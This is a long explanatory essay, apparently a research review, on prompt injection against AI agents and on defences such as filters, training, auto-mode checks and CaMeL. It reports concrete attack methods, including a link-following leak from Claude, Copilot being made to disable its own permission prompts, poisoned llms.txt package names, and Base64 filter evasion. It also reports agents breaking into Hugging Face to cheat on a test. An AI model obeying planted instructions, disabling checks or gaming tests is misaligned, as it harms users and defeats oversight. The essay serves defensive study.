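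Anthropic had a stricter rule for Claude, its chatbot. Claude could open a web address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or it appeared on a page that Claude had already opened. This stopped an attacker from having Claude build a new address with private data in it. In 2026 Ayush Paul got round the rule by building a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and further links behind each one. In text on the site, he told Claude that it had to find its user's profile by following the links letter by letter. Claude did so, and the user's name, home city and employer appeared in the site's log. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links on pages it has fetched.

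The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that can delete files or make payments can do damage without sending data out, as Willison acknowledges. Fogel called the trifecta a helpful rule of thumb but said research had already shown attacks working with only two of its elements. Poireault's report gives no example. If Fogel meant attacks that destroy or alter things, he and Willison agree. An example of data theft with one element truly missing, however, would refute Willison's central claim.

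A more practical objection is that somebody has to apply the rule, and Willison himself thinks it is unreasonable to expect ordinary users to check every combination of tools they install.

### Rehberger's attacks on products

Johann Rehberger's daily reports in August 2025 covered so many companies' products that it was hard to blame the problem on one careless developer. In one report, he described how planted text could get GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to change its own settings so that it no longer asked the user for permission. It could then run any command on the user's computer.

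A year later Rehberger attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running in auto mode, which replaces the user's approval of each step with an automatic check. Willison, who calls him "one of the most credible prompt injection researchers active today", relays the result in *647 posts tagged “security”*. Rehberger got the agent to download and unpack an archive, then run harmless-looking code that loaded a malicious file from it. He claims this works 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked its command.

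After a reader objected, Willison agreed that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Instead, the model ran ordinary code in a place where an attacker had left a trap.

### Pointing agents to names that nobody owns

A 2026 study found openings for such traps on the websites of large companies. Programmers routinely download ready-made packages of code by name from public registries, where anyone can claim an unused name. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for AI agents and may tell them which packages to install.

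Researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that they found 8,265 of these files, and that 120 of them, each on a different site, pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, which identifies the startup as Pandex, gives the count as 8,565 files. Some of the unregistered names were misspelled, and others belonged to packages that had moved or no longer existed.

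The researchers registered a handful of the free names and uploaded harmless packages under them that contacted the researchers' server when run. Within an hour, the server received a response from a machine at a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more responses followed, from other Fortune 500 companies and from startups. The packages also recorded which program had started each installation. These programs included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

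Pandex also tested agents directly with a one-sentence request to build a small project using a company's documentation. The request didn't mention llms.txt or contain a link. According to Tom's Hardware, two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, ran the test package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 on a medium setting did so 30% of the time. Models that work more independently were generally more likely to run it.

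A person following the same documentation might well have installed the same package. The companies had published the bad instructions themselves, and in most cases no attacker was involved. But an agent can follow such an instruction without anyone reading it first. The few dozen responses show that agents inside large companies do this, but not how often.

At least one attacker had used the trick before Pandex. The file on the website of Clerk, which provides login systems, contained a command naming a package that Clerk had never registered. The attacker had claimed the name and put malware there, according to Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026). Clerk corrected the file and said that agents which already had its own plugin were safe but that others could have installed the malware, though Xakep does not report that any did.

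This route may also be more limited than the study suggests. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) notes that agents and search crawlers rarely request llms.txt files. Deliberate attacks through these files are also uncommon. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found prompt injections in only a few of the 584,107 files it examined.

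But agents can also pick a bad package without reading any file. Glow Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, studied coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server (a program that connects an agent to a tool). In 98% of them, the server's name seemed to come from the model's training data, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). In one session, the agent looked the package up, read that it was deprecated and installed it anyway. One of the abandoned servers has a flaw that lets a prompt injection run any command on the computer, though Glow Labs had not seen anyone exploit it.

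### How much harm is on record

In September 2025 Willison told The Economist that "we’ve not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". By November 2026 no public case had clearly involved a theft of that size, although researchers had shown that dozens of products were vulnerable.

The February 2026 break-in at Cline is the best-documented case of an intruder using prompt injection against a real company, but the estimated number of downloads does not show how many users lost data or money.

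Security vendors describe a much larger problem, but they sell protection against it and often count something other than successful attacks. Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers the company flagged as suspicious contained prompt injections or tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's description). Of the flagged agent skills (sets of instructions that users add to an agent), 44% directed agents to send data out. Both percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show how common the problem is among all components or whether any data was sent.

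Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a family of skills that made agents run a program for stealing passwords and other secrets. The installation counter showed more than 1.7 million installations by 2 August 2026. But that count can include several installations by the same user, and it began before 11 July, when attackers made the skills malicious.

Thieves have also profited from coding agents without planting instructions in content a model was reading for its user. ReversingLabs reports that an AI agent added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading program, giving the attackers access to the user's wallets. In another case, malware in popular packages looked for AI tools on developers' computers as part of its search for secrets. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that this led to the theft of thousands of developers' credentials. Counting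 these cases as prompt injection would make its record look worse than it is.

The true total could still be higher than the public one. Xakep points out that when an agent installs a malicious package, the activity looks to security software like a trusted program downloading from a trusted registry. Anna's attacker deleted the evidence, and a company that discovered such a theft might not announce it.

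Criminals may also have had little need for prompt injection so far, because they can still succeed by fooling people. In September 2026 the security team for the programming language Rust warned that attackers were inviting well-known developers to video calls, supposedly about a job or a project, and then persuading them to install something. The trick had already worked at least once.

### Willison's forecast for 2026

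In January 2026 Willison predicted "a Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026). He took the comparison from an essay by Rehberger, which he had recommended in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for what happens when organisations ignore safety rules, get away with it and come to regard the risk as normal. It is one explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Willison included himself among the people who give coding agents almost unlimited access to their computers and feel safer each time nothing goes wrong.

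The worst version he imagined was a worm, an attack that spreads by itself. A prompt injection would take over a programmer's computer, add itself to the packages the programmer publishes, and reach everyone who installed them. He admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing attack, and that he had been wrong each time.

The forecast had not come true by mid-November 2026. The Cline break-in came closest to his scenario, since it began with planted text and ended with an unauthorised release, but an intruder published that release and there is no report that it spread further by itself. The attack on Hugging Face in July was a far bigger story, but nobody had planted instructions for the agents, which broke in to cheat on a test, as Willison explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026).

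The Hugging Face attack could count as the disaster on a loose reading of "coding agent security". Willison apparently did not count it, because on 8 August, more than two weeks after writing about the attack, he still hoped to be "proved wrong by the end of this year". He did not say in any of his security posts from then until 18 November that the forecast had come true.

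## Defences built into the model: training, filters and how good is good enough

In 2022 Riley Goodside made an early attempt to get a model to resist planted instructions by adding a warning to GPT-3's prompt, but it failed at once. Developers have since written better warnings, trained models on examples of attacks and added separate models that screen incoming text. These defences stop many ordinary attacks. Researchers disagree about how much they help against an attacker who studies them, and about what failure rate users should accept.

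### Warnings, training and filters

A warning is the easiest defence to add, because the developer only has to edit the prompt. Nasr and colleagues recall that the first warnings were short commands, such as an order not to browse the web, and that attackers learned to cancel them by planting the opposite command. Later versions try to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material.

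Training changes the model's weights. David Wagner's group at Berkeley developed two well-known methods, StruQ and SecAlign. Suppose Anna's inbox contains the hidden order to forward her password-reset messages. In StruQ, the developer gives the model this inbox together with the summary it would have written without the hidden order, and adjusts the weights to make that summary more likely. In symbols, training lowers the average, over many such examples, of

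−log *P*(clean answer given contaminated text)

SecAlign takes two answers to the same inbox and trains the model to prefer the one that does what Anna asked over the one that obeys the planted instruction. Both methods build their examples from templates or hand-written attacks, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE*, so the training covers a limited range of attacks.

A filter is a separate, usually small model that reads incoming text and blocks anything resembling an attack. A company can add one without retraining its main model. But a planted instruction may look ordinary. For example, one filter let through a claim that company policy required the assistant to delete a temporary file whenever a meeting moved. Only a reader who knew that no such policy existed would find this suspicious.

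The agent also has to remain useful. A model can deal with a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent that stops work whenever an email contains a planted instruction lets the attacker ruin the user's task. In one test, an agent protected by the PromptGuard filter finished only 16% of its users' tasks while under attack, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The filter discarded the whole email or document along with the injection. A version of the same agent that He and colleagues trained with their own method finished 58%.

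### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, covers all three kinds of defence. Nasr and colleagues later presented it at the USENIX Security conference. The paper's fourteen authors include Carlini, Tramèr and employees of three competing companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another author, Chawin Sitawarin, helped to break StruQ, a defence he had developed with Wagner and two others.

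Three of the twelve defences relied on prompts, three on training, four on filters and two on hidden checks. MELON, one of the hidden checks, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise. If the agent takes the same actions, instructions in the outside text probably caused them.

All the attacks follow the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some texts, scores the results, keeps the most promising and revises them. Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack:

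- Gradient attacks work like Zou and Kolter's program. The researchers tried one against a single defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by trial and error. The attacking model received the methods section of the paper describing the defence, and its weights changed as it learned which texts worked.
- Search leaves the attacking model's weights alone. The model rewrites earlier attempts, a second model scores them from 1 to 10, and a program keeps a varied pool of the best, for up to 800 attempts per task.
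- More than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's steps, but the organisers did not tell them whether a defence was running.

The researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best against each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although the original papers on those defences had mostly reported success rates near zero. With one model, for example, Spotlighting let through 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones.

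That model was Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that Wagner and others had already trained to resist injections. Even without Spotlighting, only 5% of the fixed attacks succeeded against it. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28% succeeded with Spotlighting and 30% with no defence.

The table gives results for two models on AgentDojo, Edoardo Debenedetti's test suite for agents. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, so the table shows only the search attack for that model.

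| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack succeeds | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search attack succeeds | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ordinary tasks finished | GPT-5 Mini: search attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |
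| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the researchers ran each search once on about 80 tasks and the results vary from run to run. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent finished. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary tasks but stopped almost no attacks.

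The defences based on training did no better. The attack on StruQ worked in every case, usually by imitating a message from the system's developer. Meta-SecAlign's designers had reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Training did slow the attacker down. A typical successful search took 37 attempts against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 14 against the ordinary Llama model.

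GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks best. The researchers believe a larger budget would have broken it too, but they did not show this. *PISmith* (2026) later lent their view some support. It describes an attacking model that reached a 95% success rate against the smaller GPT-5 Nano on another test suite, where every fixed attack had failed. That rate apparently allows ten attempts per task.

Nasr and colleagues report that the human competitors beat every challenge. A few of the published success rates are 0.0%, which fits this claim only if rounding hid a handful of successes. People and the search program both attacked 29 setups. At least one person succeeded on each, and the program succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each setup while the program had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 managed 75%.

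### Schulhoff's case that nobody can patch a model

Sander Schulhoff, who organised the competition with his LearnPrompting colleague Michael Ilie, teaches a course on attacking and securing AI systems. He draws a stronger conclusion than the paper does. "You can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain", he said in *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast.

Training a model against an attack makes that attack less likely to work, but it does not give the developer the near-certainty that a programmer has after fixing a bug in ordinary software. The same attack may still work, and so may the next variation of it.

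In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff criticises companies that sell automated attack tools together with filters, which he calls guardrails. An attack tool can break any current language model, so customers learn little about their own product from a successful demonstration. The vendor then offers a filter as the remedy, but Schulhoff says flatly that filters do not work.

One of his reasons is that a filter is usually less capable than the model it protects. An attacker can write an instruction in Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. According to the summary *Sander Schulhoff on AI Security and Guardrails*, the filter can't decode the instruction and lets it through, but the main model decodes and follows it. A company could close this gap by using an equally capable model as the filter, but it would have to pay to run two large models.

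The paper Schulhoff helped to lead is less critical of filters, describing them as limited but useful, since they block some "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". The competition supports his view that filters fail against determined attackers, but it doesn't show that they are useless to a company whose attackers mostly copy known attacks.

### When more training attacks give a weaker defence

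If training on a few known attacks fails, developers can generate thousands of new ones. An automated attacker finds texts that fool the model, and the developer trains the model on them. In November 2026, He and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, tested whether a better attacker produces a better defence.

They ran PISmith and an older program, RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks and recorded the success rate of the most successful one. Two of the three attacks could revise their text about 250 times per task.

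The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The best attack hijacked it on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other copy on 11. The researchers repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a second training method, and the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four tests.

Only the first of those differences is large. The other two tests that went the same way had counts of 11 against 10 and 8 against 6, and the exception had 5 against 6. Differences this small could easily be chance. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because the team picked ones on which simple attacks already worked, as Help Net Security notes. The study gives good reason to doubt that a larger collection guarantees a stronger defence, but only weak evidence that a larger collection usually makes the defence worse.

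He and colleagues suggest that the attacking programs find one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and keep rewording it. Both programs receive rewards for variety, but those rewards depend on wording, so RL-Hammer could earn them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. When the researchers sorted both collections of attacks by technique, they found that new techniques soon stopped appearing. A language model did part of that sorting, and nobody has checked its judgement against a person's.

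The two training methods also affected how useful the agents remained. One method imitates clean answers, as StruQ does. The other lets the agent act and gives it a reward:

*r* = *u* × (1 − *a*)

Here *u* is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and *a* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the attacker but leaves the user's task unfinished scores zero, the same as one that carries out the attacker's task, so it can learn little from the reward about which mistake it made.

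Imitation gave the lower hijacking rates, but the share of ordinary tasks the Llama agent finished fell from 40% to about 16%. The agent may have been hijacked less often partly because it did less of anything.

The researchers' system, PIPETTE, gives the attacking program an extra reward for using a new technique. Attackers that kept revising their texts broke the resulting models on at most 4 of the 40 tasks, and the models finished about as many ordinary tasks as before. These results, reported by the system's designers, are encouraging, but the attacker was only a small model, and the researchers accept that an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

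### Anthropic's tests in 2026

The strongest recent evidence for progress comes from Anthropic's tests of its own product. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports several tests of the automatic check that replaces a user's approval of each command. The check blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Separate probes scan web pages and files for planted instructions and warn Claude about them.

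Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to build 72 prompt-injection scenarios and try each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a similar check, was 5.8%, though OpenAI released a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them on the newer ones. The test therefore does not meet the rule about adaptive attacks, although Carlini and Javier Rando, who have both argued for such attacks, contributed to the article. The newer Claude models resisted almost as well with auto mode switched off, when an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded. So the result mainly reflects the models themselves and gives little evidence of what the check adds.

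The true failure rate could be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a true rate of about 0.4% would produce no successes one time in twenty. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent. If all ten always had the same result, the effective sample size would be 72, and a true rate of about 4% would be just as compatible with zero successes. Neither figure covers attacks designed specifically for these models.

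Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, gave the check a harder test. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones got through. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks it had held back. The share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find the check's weaknesses.

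The other large test compared auto mode with people. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. In each session, the firm replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it would have let through, the testers refused six.

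The testers also grew less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than the owner of a real project. Anthropic adds that its users approve 97% of requests, but this is weak evidence of how careful they are, because most requests are harmless.

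Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. But he objects that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wants independent confirmation of the injection result. Cat Wu of Anthropic had told him that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and her colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that they should have called the article "defeating the lethal trifecta".

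Willison described an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop. In it, a software package comes with ordinary-looking instructions for running its tests, and one step fetches a second package that steals data. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported an attack on auto mode by Rehberger that also hid the malicious code behind a routine step.

### Whether 99% is good enough

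In application security, Willison writes, "99% is a failing grade". The Economist draws a comparison to Victorian bridges and would accept some failures, relying on redundancy. The risk depends on how often an attacker can try as well as on the failure rate, so the rate alone can't settle the argument.

Suppose an attacker sends Anna one planted message a day, and each has a 1% chance of fooling her assistant, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has worked passes 50% on day 69 and reaches 97% after a year. If better training cuts the daily chance to 0.1%, the chance over a year falls to 31%, and at 0.01% to under 4%.

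In the human competition, only two or three in every thousand submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini when prompt sandwiching protected it, but so many people tried that somebody still got through.

The calculation is wrong if the attempts aren't independent. The 1% might mean that the attack always works on one inbox in a hundred and never on the rest. Anna's risk then stays at 1% however often the attacker sends her the same message. But an attacker who sends it to 10,000 people gets into about 100 inboxes on the first day.

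Attackers also learn from their failures. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and between 8.3% and 19% succeeded within 15 rounds. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 14% of attacks would succeed within 15 rounds, so the averages alone look compatible with independent attempts.

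A model's average failure rate can hide a serious weakness in one scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 8.3% of the time overall but 60% of the time in one scenario, where GPT-5.4 failed only 7% of the time. If the scenarios counted equally, that one accounted for about a third of Opus's failures. An attacker who knew about it would start there, and the average would then be a poor guide to how often the model failed.

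The case for using several defences also depends on their failing independently. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in 10,000. But an attacker looks for a text that fools both. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks still worked against several filters combined.

Layers that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. Boaz Barak, a professor at Harvard, argued for several lines of defence in a lecture that his student Ege Cakar wrote up. He pointed out that banks rely heavily on detecting fraud and reversing it afterwards. This makes some failures tolerable, since Anna's bank may recover the money if her assistant makes a bad payment, but it doesn't help once her private data has leaked.

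Barak fears that prompt injection will become "the buffer overflow of the 2020's". Buffer overflows are memory errors that programmers kept patching for decades before turning to languages that prevent them. Carlini, a guest at the same seminar, said that people build secure systems by making sure they understand every piece, and that nobody can do this with a language model. He still favoured defending at several levels.

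Anthropic applies a different standard, asking whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests. By Anthropic's own figures it is, since the testers missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode's check did. But auto mode lets agents work for longer without anyone watching. If that exposed a user to more than eight times as many dangerous commands, more would get through in total than when the user approved requests manually.

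In *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, Google describes filters and model-level checks but concedes that "no detector catches every injection attempt". It therefore adds fixed rules outside the model that limit which web addresses Gemini can open, whether or not an attack has been detected.

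## Defences built around the model: limiting what a deceived agent can do

Some researchers assume that planted text will sometimes deceive a model. They therefore put ordinary software between the model and its tools so that a deceived agent can do little harm. The software applies fixed rules, which text in an email cannot override.

Florian Tramèr, who leads the Secure and Private AI Lab at ETH Zurich, came to this position after years of breaking other people's defences. Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer* lists a doctorate from Stanford and a year at Google Brain. In Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, he says models have become better at telling instructions from data but are "still very, very far from being reliable". Edoardo Debenedetti joined Tramèr's lab as a doctoral student after a master's degree at EPFL in Lausanne and an internship at a Swiss cyber-defence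 centre, according to EPFL's *CYBER-DEFENCE FELLOWSHIPS*.

In 2025, Ilia Shumailov gave a talk at Cambridge called *Is it even possible to defend AI agents against attacks in practice?* He took his doctorate there and was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. He now runs the AI Sequrity Company, where Debenedetti also works, so both have a commercial interest in defences of this kind.

### Willison's two models

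Simon Willison sketched the basic design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads outside material. A quarantined model reads that material and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries material between them.

Suppose Anna asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model outputs a command to fetch it. The controller fetches the email, stores the text as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then outputs a command to summarise $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model outputs a command to show Anna $VAR2. An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it never reaches a model that could carry it out.

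Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be hard to build and annoying to use, and a single mistake that let outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker might also use a poisoned summary to trick Anna into pasting her data into the attacker's website.

The design had another flaw, which Willison had missed. Suppose Anna tells her agent, "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting. His address is in the notes." An attacker with access to the notes has replaced Bob's address with their own. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model extracts the false address, and the agent sends the document to the attacker.

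### CaMeL step by step

Debenedetti, Shumailov, Carlini, Tramèr and six colleagues tried to fix this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025) with a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025) describes how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

Before anything opens the notes, the privileged model turns Anna's request into a complete program. Simplified, it looks like this:

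```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(address, document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. If the notes also contain an order to forward Anna's password-reset messages, nothing happens, because no line of the program forwards them and the notes can't add one.

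As it runs, the interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Any value derived from another inherits its label, so the address taken from the notes carries their label even though a model extracted it.

The interpreter checks a policy before each use of a tool. The policy always allows reading the notes, but it allows sending an email only if the recipient is trusted. The attacker's address came from an untrusted file and isn't among Anna's approved contacts, so the interpreter stops and prompts her.

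But if Anna has never written to Bob, CaMeL will prompt her about his real address in the same way. She then has to notice which address is wrong, but the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this problem, which they call user fatigue. They also concede that somebody has to write and update the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through.

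He still called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't rely on adding more AI. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) said it "seems like an important advance".

### What gets past it

Most of these designs are tested on *AgentDojo* (2024), a test suite built by Debenedetti, Tramèr and four colleagues. It gives an agent 97 ordinary jobs in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. The original version combined these jobs with planted instructions to create 629 security tests.

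CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that two injections succeeded in the designers' own test. One was hardly an attack, since the agent quoted some hotel reviews word for word and the scoring program found the attacker's text in the answer. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a document specified, and the attacker had replaced the document.

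CaMeL's threat model excludes that second case, because the user told the agent to obey the file. Garby and colleagues built a rival system with machine-checked security proofs, and it failed on the same kind of task, in two of 1,296 runs. They think such cases mark the limit of any defence that works by tracking where data came from, since a label recording a bill's source can't show that the bill is false.

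An attacker can also exploit choices that the plan leaves open. If the program does one thing when a file contains a certain word and another thing when it doesn't, whoever controls the file picks the action. Researchers call this branch steering. In the most extreme case that Garby and colleagues saw, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose any of them. CaMeL's policies were switched off in that test.

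Agents that operate a computer through its screen must make many such choices. For example, a plan for browsing the web needs a step for dismissing cookie notices, and an attacker can display a fake one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), whose authors include Shumailov and Tramèr, adapts the design to these agents. It reports that even an extra check by two models had difficulty telling fake notices from real ones without disrupting ordinary work.

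Garby and colleagues also found mistakes in the way CaMeL tracks labels. For example, a program might set a variable to "rich" and then change it to "poor" if Anna's bank balance is below some threshold. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program makes the change. When her balance is high, the variable keeps its public label even though it reveals that her balance is high. The agent can then email it to anyone.

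A second leak comes from retries. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL tries again, and whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret. Enough attempts would reveal the whole secret. To exploit either leak, somebody would have to get the agent to run a program with the right structure, so these are gaps in the guarantee more than ready-made attacks. The gaps still matter because the guarantee was the reason for preferring CaMeL to a filter.

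### When agents give orders to other agents

The protection also fails when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, including Shumailov, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They asked it to summarise some job applications stored in a database and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

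The agent that read the database ignored the planted order, and so did the agent in charge. But the agent in charge included the summary, with the order still in it, in its message to a third agent that handled email and Slack. The third agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the order and wrote a program that sent the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. They tried 949 attacks on each of five models in a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the two channels.

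The same paper replies to Garby and colleagues. It accepts the labelling mistake, which the new system inherits, and says the interpreter needs repair. It says the retry leak does not apply, because the new system doesn't retry. It also concedes that the system permits branch steering, which Garby's stricter definition of security would rule out.

### What the protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as nearly eliminating successful attacks on AgentDojo "while maintaining comparable task performance". Other teams that have since run CaMeL confirm that it stops nearly all the attacks, but not that it maintains comparable task performance.

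*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw finished 59. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents finished just 24.9% of ordinary tasks, down from 59.4% without a defence, and used more than three times as much text per task.

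Both papers promote a rival design, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, report a smaller loss. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

The difference between models makes sense, because much of the lost performance comes from having to plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs another can open that too, but CaMeL's privileged model has to plan for the second file in advance. A stronger model anticipates more and makes fewer programming mistakes. For one of the small models that Xu and colleagues tested, 68% of runs produced no working program.

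But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their figures leave out the other main drawback. Garby and colleagues tested it with and without policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A few attacks succeeded when policies were off. Turning policies on blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it also cut success on ordinary tasks by about half, to 18 of 48 runs. Both models they tested got exactly 18, which suggests that the policies set the limit and a better model would not have raised it.

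Some of those tasks may be impossible to do safely without asking someone. TypeGuard, another system with strict policies, had a similar fall on the Slack tasks, and its designers remarked that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Anna's request about Bob is one of these, because she asks the agent to send a private document to an address found only in an untrusted file.

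Xu and colleagues take this idea to its conclusion in CapLite, where ordinary code lets an agent send, pay or delete only if Anna's own request states the recipient, the amount or the item. Otherwise, the system asks her. None of the 13,935 attacks got past this rule, but the agents finished only 28.1% of the ordinary tasks. The test counted every question to the user as a failure, so a user willing to answer the questions would get somewhat more done.

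AgentDojo is also a flawed benchmark. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that some of its attacks overwrite the bill the agent has to pay, so no defence could let the agent finish the task. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, who suspect that it associated the setting with attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every planted instruction without any defence, perhaps only because the instructions are out of date.

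*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against an undefended agent and 2.5% of the time against CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of the tasks. A competing defence let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. Many companies would choose this defence, but more attacks may succeed if attackers adapt to it, as they did to the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

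A company that borrows only the general idea of CaMeL may avoid its drawbacks but also lose its protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version on agents that type commands into a computer and found no clear fall in successful attacks, but cautions that this result applies only to its own adaptation.

### The Rule of Two

Meta, which owns Facebook, published a much simpler rule in October 2025. Its Agents Rule of Two lists three properties of an agent:

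- it processes input that an attacker could have written;
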